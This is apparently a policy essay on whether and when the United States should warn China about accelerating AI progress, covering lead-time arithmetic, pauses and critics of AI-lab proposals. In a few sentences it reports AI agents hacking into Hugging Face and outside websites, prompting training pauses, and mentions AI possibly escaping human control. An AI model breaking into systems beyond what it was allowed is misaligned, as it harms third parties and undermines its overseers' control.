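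Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that an AI race has momentum, because better AI helps its owner build even better AI. They agree that this gives a country already ahead a reason to race harder. But they argue that two evenly matched competitors would gain little from their first steps, because each could match the other's.

This reply isn't convincing. If leads compound, a small early lead may decide who gets a large one later, which gives evenly matched competitors a strong reason to seize it. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, rivals who discover that they are close take great risks when a tiny lead decides the race. Closeness therefore makes a truce more attractive to both sides, but also makes the race more dangerous if they can't agree on one.

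Goldstein and Salib want much more openness than a warning would involve. They propose a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, and enough transparency for each country to be confident that nobody else has a better model. They do not discuss a finding of AI acceleration. But if American models have started to improve twice as fast, near parity may be ending. Their argument then implies that Washington should tell Beijing soon, before the Americans become too confident of winning to want a truce.

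By October 2026, *How to Make an AI Deal With China* had added pressure to the proposal. It says that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual one. A warning sent on these terms would come with a threat as well as the offer of a deal.

The most specific proposal for a disclosure is in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. The paper proposed that American officials open the September talks with a technical briefing on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, take questions from the Chinese, and then ask outright whether China would consider slowing down. It quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thinks that honestly showing China what Americans are observing would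 be "a huge way to influence China".

The think tank argues that this does not require trust. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and it probably thinks that an uncontrollable AI is more likely to come from an American company in a hurry than from a Chinese one, so it would want to know what the Americans were doing about the danger. The think tank also wants both countries to publish their research on controlling AI, and sees a case for the United States to publish some of its own even if China doesn't.

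Other writers also want to begin with the danger. In *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, MacCarthy suggests sharing information about risks and how to reduce them, without expecting an agreement yet. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) says more bluntly that someone needs to make China "properly scared".

It is better to describe an incident than a growth rate in a first briefing, because an incident shows the danger without indicating how soon the United States might win. But an incident also shows how capable the AI is, which may have worried China's security ministry most.

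Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would share information to make the threat of sabotage work. This implies that states would regularly disclose where their big projects are and how close those projects are to running without people, though they would not need to share methods. The strategy also requires the United States to leave its data centres exposed to sabotage, whereas Aschenbrenner wants to lock the laboratories down.

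### A leader nine months ahead

An example shows what a leader gains and loses by waiting to warn its rival. Suppose the United States needs 18 more months of progress at the old pace before AI can do AI research without people, and China needs 27, which gives the United States a nine-month lead. The table shows what happens if the United States warns China now or in six months, and if either country doubles its pace while the other keeps to the old one. It assumes that the warning itself changes neither country's pace.

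| Which country has doubled its pace | When the United States tells China | American lead at that point | Time left until one country gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Now | 9 months | 9 months |
| United States | In six months | 15 months | 3 months |
| China | Now | 9 months | 13.5 months |
| China | In six months | 3 months | 7.5 months |

If the Americans are the faster side, waiting raises their lead from nine months to 15 but leaves only three months for talks. By comparison, the treaty on missile defences came almost five years after McNamara first made his case to Kosygin. With three months left, Chinese leaders would have little time to study the evidence or agree on inspections, and would probably treat the message as an ultimatum. Bohr warned in 1944 that a late offer might look like coercion.

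Telling China early may shorten the American lead, because the news may make China speed up. Suppose it adds a quarter to China's pace. The Americans then reach the critical point with a lead of 15.75 months if they tell China now, or 17.25 months if they wait. Early notice shortens their lead by a month and a half but gains six months for talks. If the news doubled China's pace, early notice would shorten the lead by six months instead. Such a large increase seems unlikely, since a briefing gives China no extra chips and much of the news is already public.

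The best argument for waiting to warn China is that a bigger lead would let the United States pause AI development. With a 15-month lead, it could announce a nine-month pause along with the warning. That would leave a year for talks, and the United States would still be six months ahead when the pause ended. But a government that told China now could also pause later, and it would have 18 months for talks. Waiting helps only if early notice would make China speed up a lot, or if Chinese leaders won't negotiate until they see that they are losing.

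If China is advancing faster, waiting is a mistake. The American lead shrinks to three months, and China catches up three months later. In the earlier example, China would by then have little reason to accept a truce. Because Washington can't be sure which country is gaining, telling China early is the safer choice.

It is also doubtful that Chinese leaders become more willing to negotiate as they fall behind. The Soviets turned down limits on missile defences when they were behind in missiles and accepted them after catching up. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* argues for negotiating from strength, but opens with an exchange in Beijing that suggests how this may look from the Chinese side. When the American author remarked that the superpowers took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build towards nuclear coordination, his Chinese counterpart replied,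 "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

Strength helps a country negotiate if it is willing to trade some of that strength away, as Nixon did with missile defences. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal would share benefits with China but leave the American lead intact, so Beijing would have much less reason to trust the result.

### Does a bigger lead make anyone more careful?

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that is further ahead takes more precautions. But a single company may not be able to use its country's whole lead for precautions. Anthropic could be nine months ahead of every Chinese developer but only weeks ahead of another American one, so it could not pause for nine months without losing its place. Amodei recognises this and says some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support. Until the government arranges that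 coordination, a longer lead over China may do little for safety.

The record so far is mixed on whether the American lead will be used for safety. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training on new models in July 2026 after their systems had hacked outside websites, but largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. On 8 September Bessent said that the United States couldn't pause because the Chinese wouldn't. An official who thought the lead should be used for safety would have asked how much of it the United States could give up.

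A bigger lead could also make the rival more desperate. In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch call leaders' sense that they must act now or never "temporal claustrophobia". They worry that if American developers paused, China might briefly catch up, and Xi might see a fleeting chance to act against Taiwan. They conclude that the United States should stay ahead.

Their historical examples suggest the opposite. Japan attacked the United States in 1941, when its leaders expected to grow only more dependent on America. Some Chinese Nationalists accepted war with Japan in 1937 because they thought Japan would be stronger every year. Chinese leaders watching the American lead grow from nine months to 15 would also expect their position to get worse. Bauschard makes this point about Amodei's plan, and warns that an overwhelming American lead might look to China like "a closing window".

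RAND's researchers still think preventive war is unlikely, and a small lead is also dangerous. The least dangerous lead is probably one that the leader visibly uses for safety. In his November essay, for example, Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that such a rule, if it started in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Washington could include such a commitment in its warning, though Beijing would need a way to check that the companies were waiting.

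### Objections to the race and to the people who want to slow it

Some critics reject the question of who is ahead. Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, asks what the United States is supposed to lead *in*. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more robots in its factories. He thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other, for example by letting it attack a power grid the other can't defend. He also points out that Amodei fears AI may escape human control, yet when writing about China assumes AI will remain a tool that governments control.

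The reply is that AI that speeds up its own development could soon produce an advantage in almost anything, so anyone who waits to see a particular gap may wait too long. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But his questions would make a warning better. The doubled pace that METR reported applies to well-specified tasks, and a briefing that said so would alarm Chinese generals less than one that said America was pulling ahead in AI.

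The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that Washington's winner-takes-all view of AI raises the risk of conflict, possibly over Taiwan. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues, in reply to Amodei, that dangers on the scale he describes need governance beyond the democracies, and calls for the United Nations to start work on verification. Stimson, by contrast, wanted to approach Moscow directly about the atomic bomb. A public process on AI would make it harder to give a rival a frank private warning.

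AI Impacts, a research group, doubts that the pressure to race is as irresistible as company leaders say. It asks why the heads of the leading laboratories, who warn of enormous danger, couldn't arrange a mutual pause, and what stops them from talking to China's leader. This was partly tested in September, when Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's essay, but by the end of November Amodei was still asking for legislation.

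Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but doesn't want him to set the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race it wanted to slow. He is especially doubtful about evaluators who work inside the companies. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires them to be there. He predicts that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers on a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there.

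This objection matters for disclosure because METR's findings are the main evidence an American warning would cite, and an official in Beijing could use Karpf's argument to dismiss them. Leavy (2026), however, calls the slowdown plan "a gift to China", so it is unclear whom the plan favours.

A warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it. METR has contradicted Anthropic in public, including over whether Anthropic's models might already have crossed the acceleration threshold in July. Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, writes that it sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its own interests and sometimes doesn't. The US government could make its warning more credible by having its own experts examine the evidence at several companies, including ones that oppose a slowdown. It should also keep Anthropic's requests for tighter chip controls out of the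 briefing, because they would give a Chinese reader good reason to doubt the rest.
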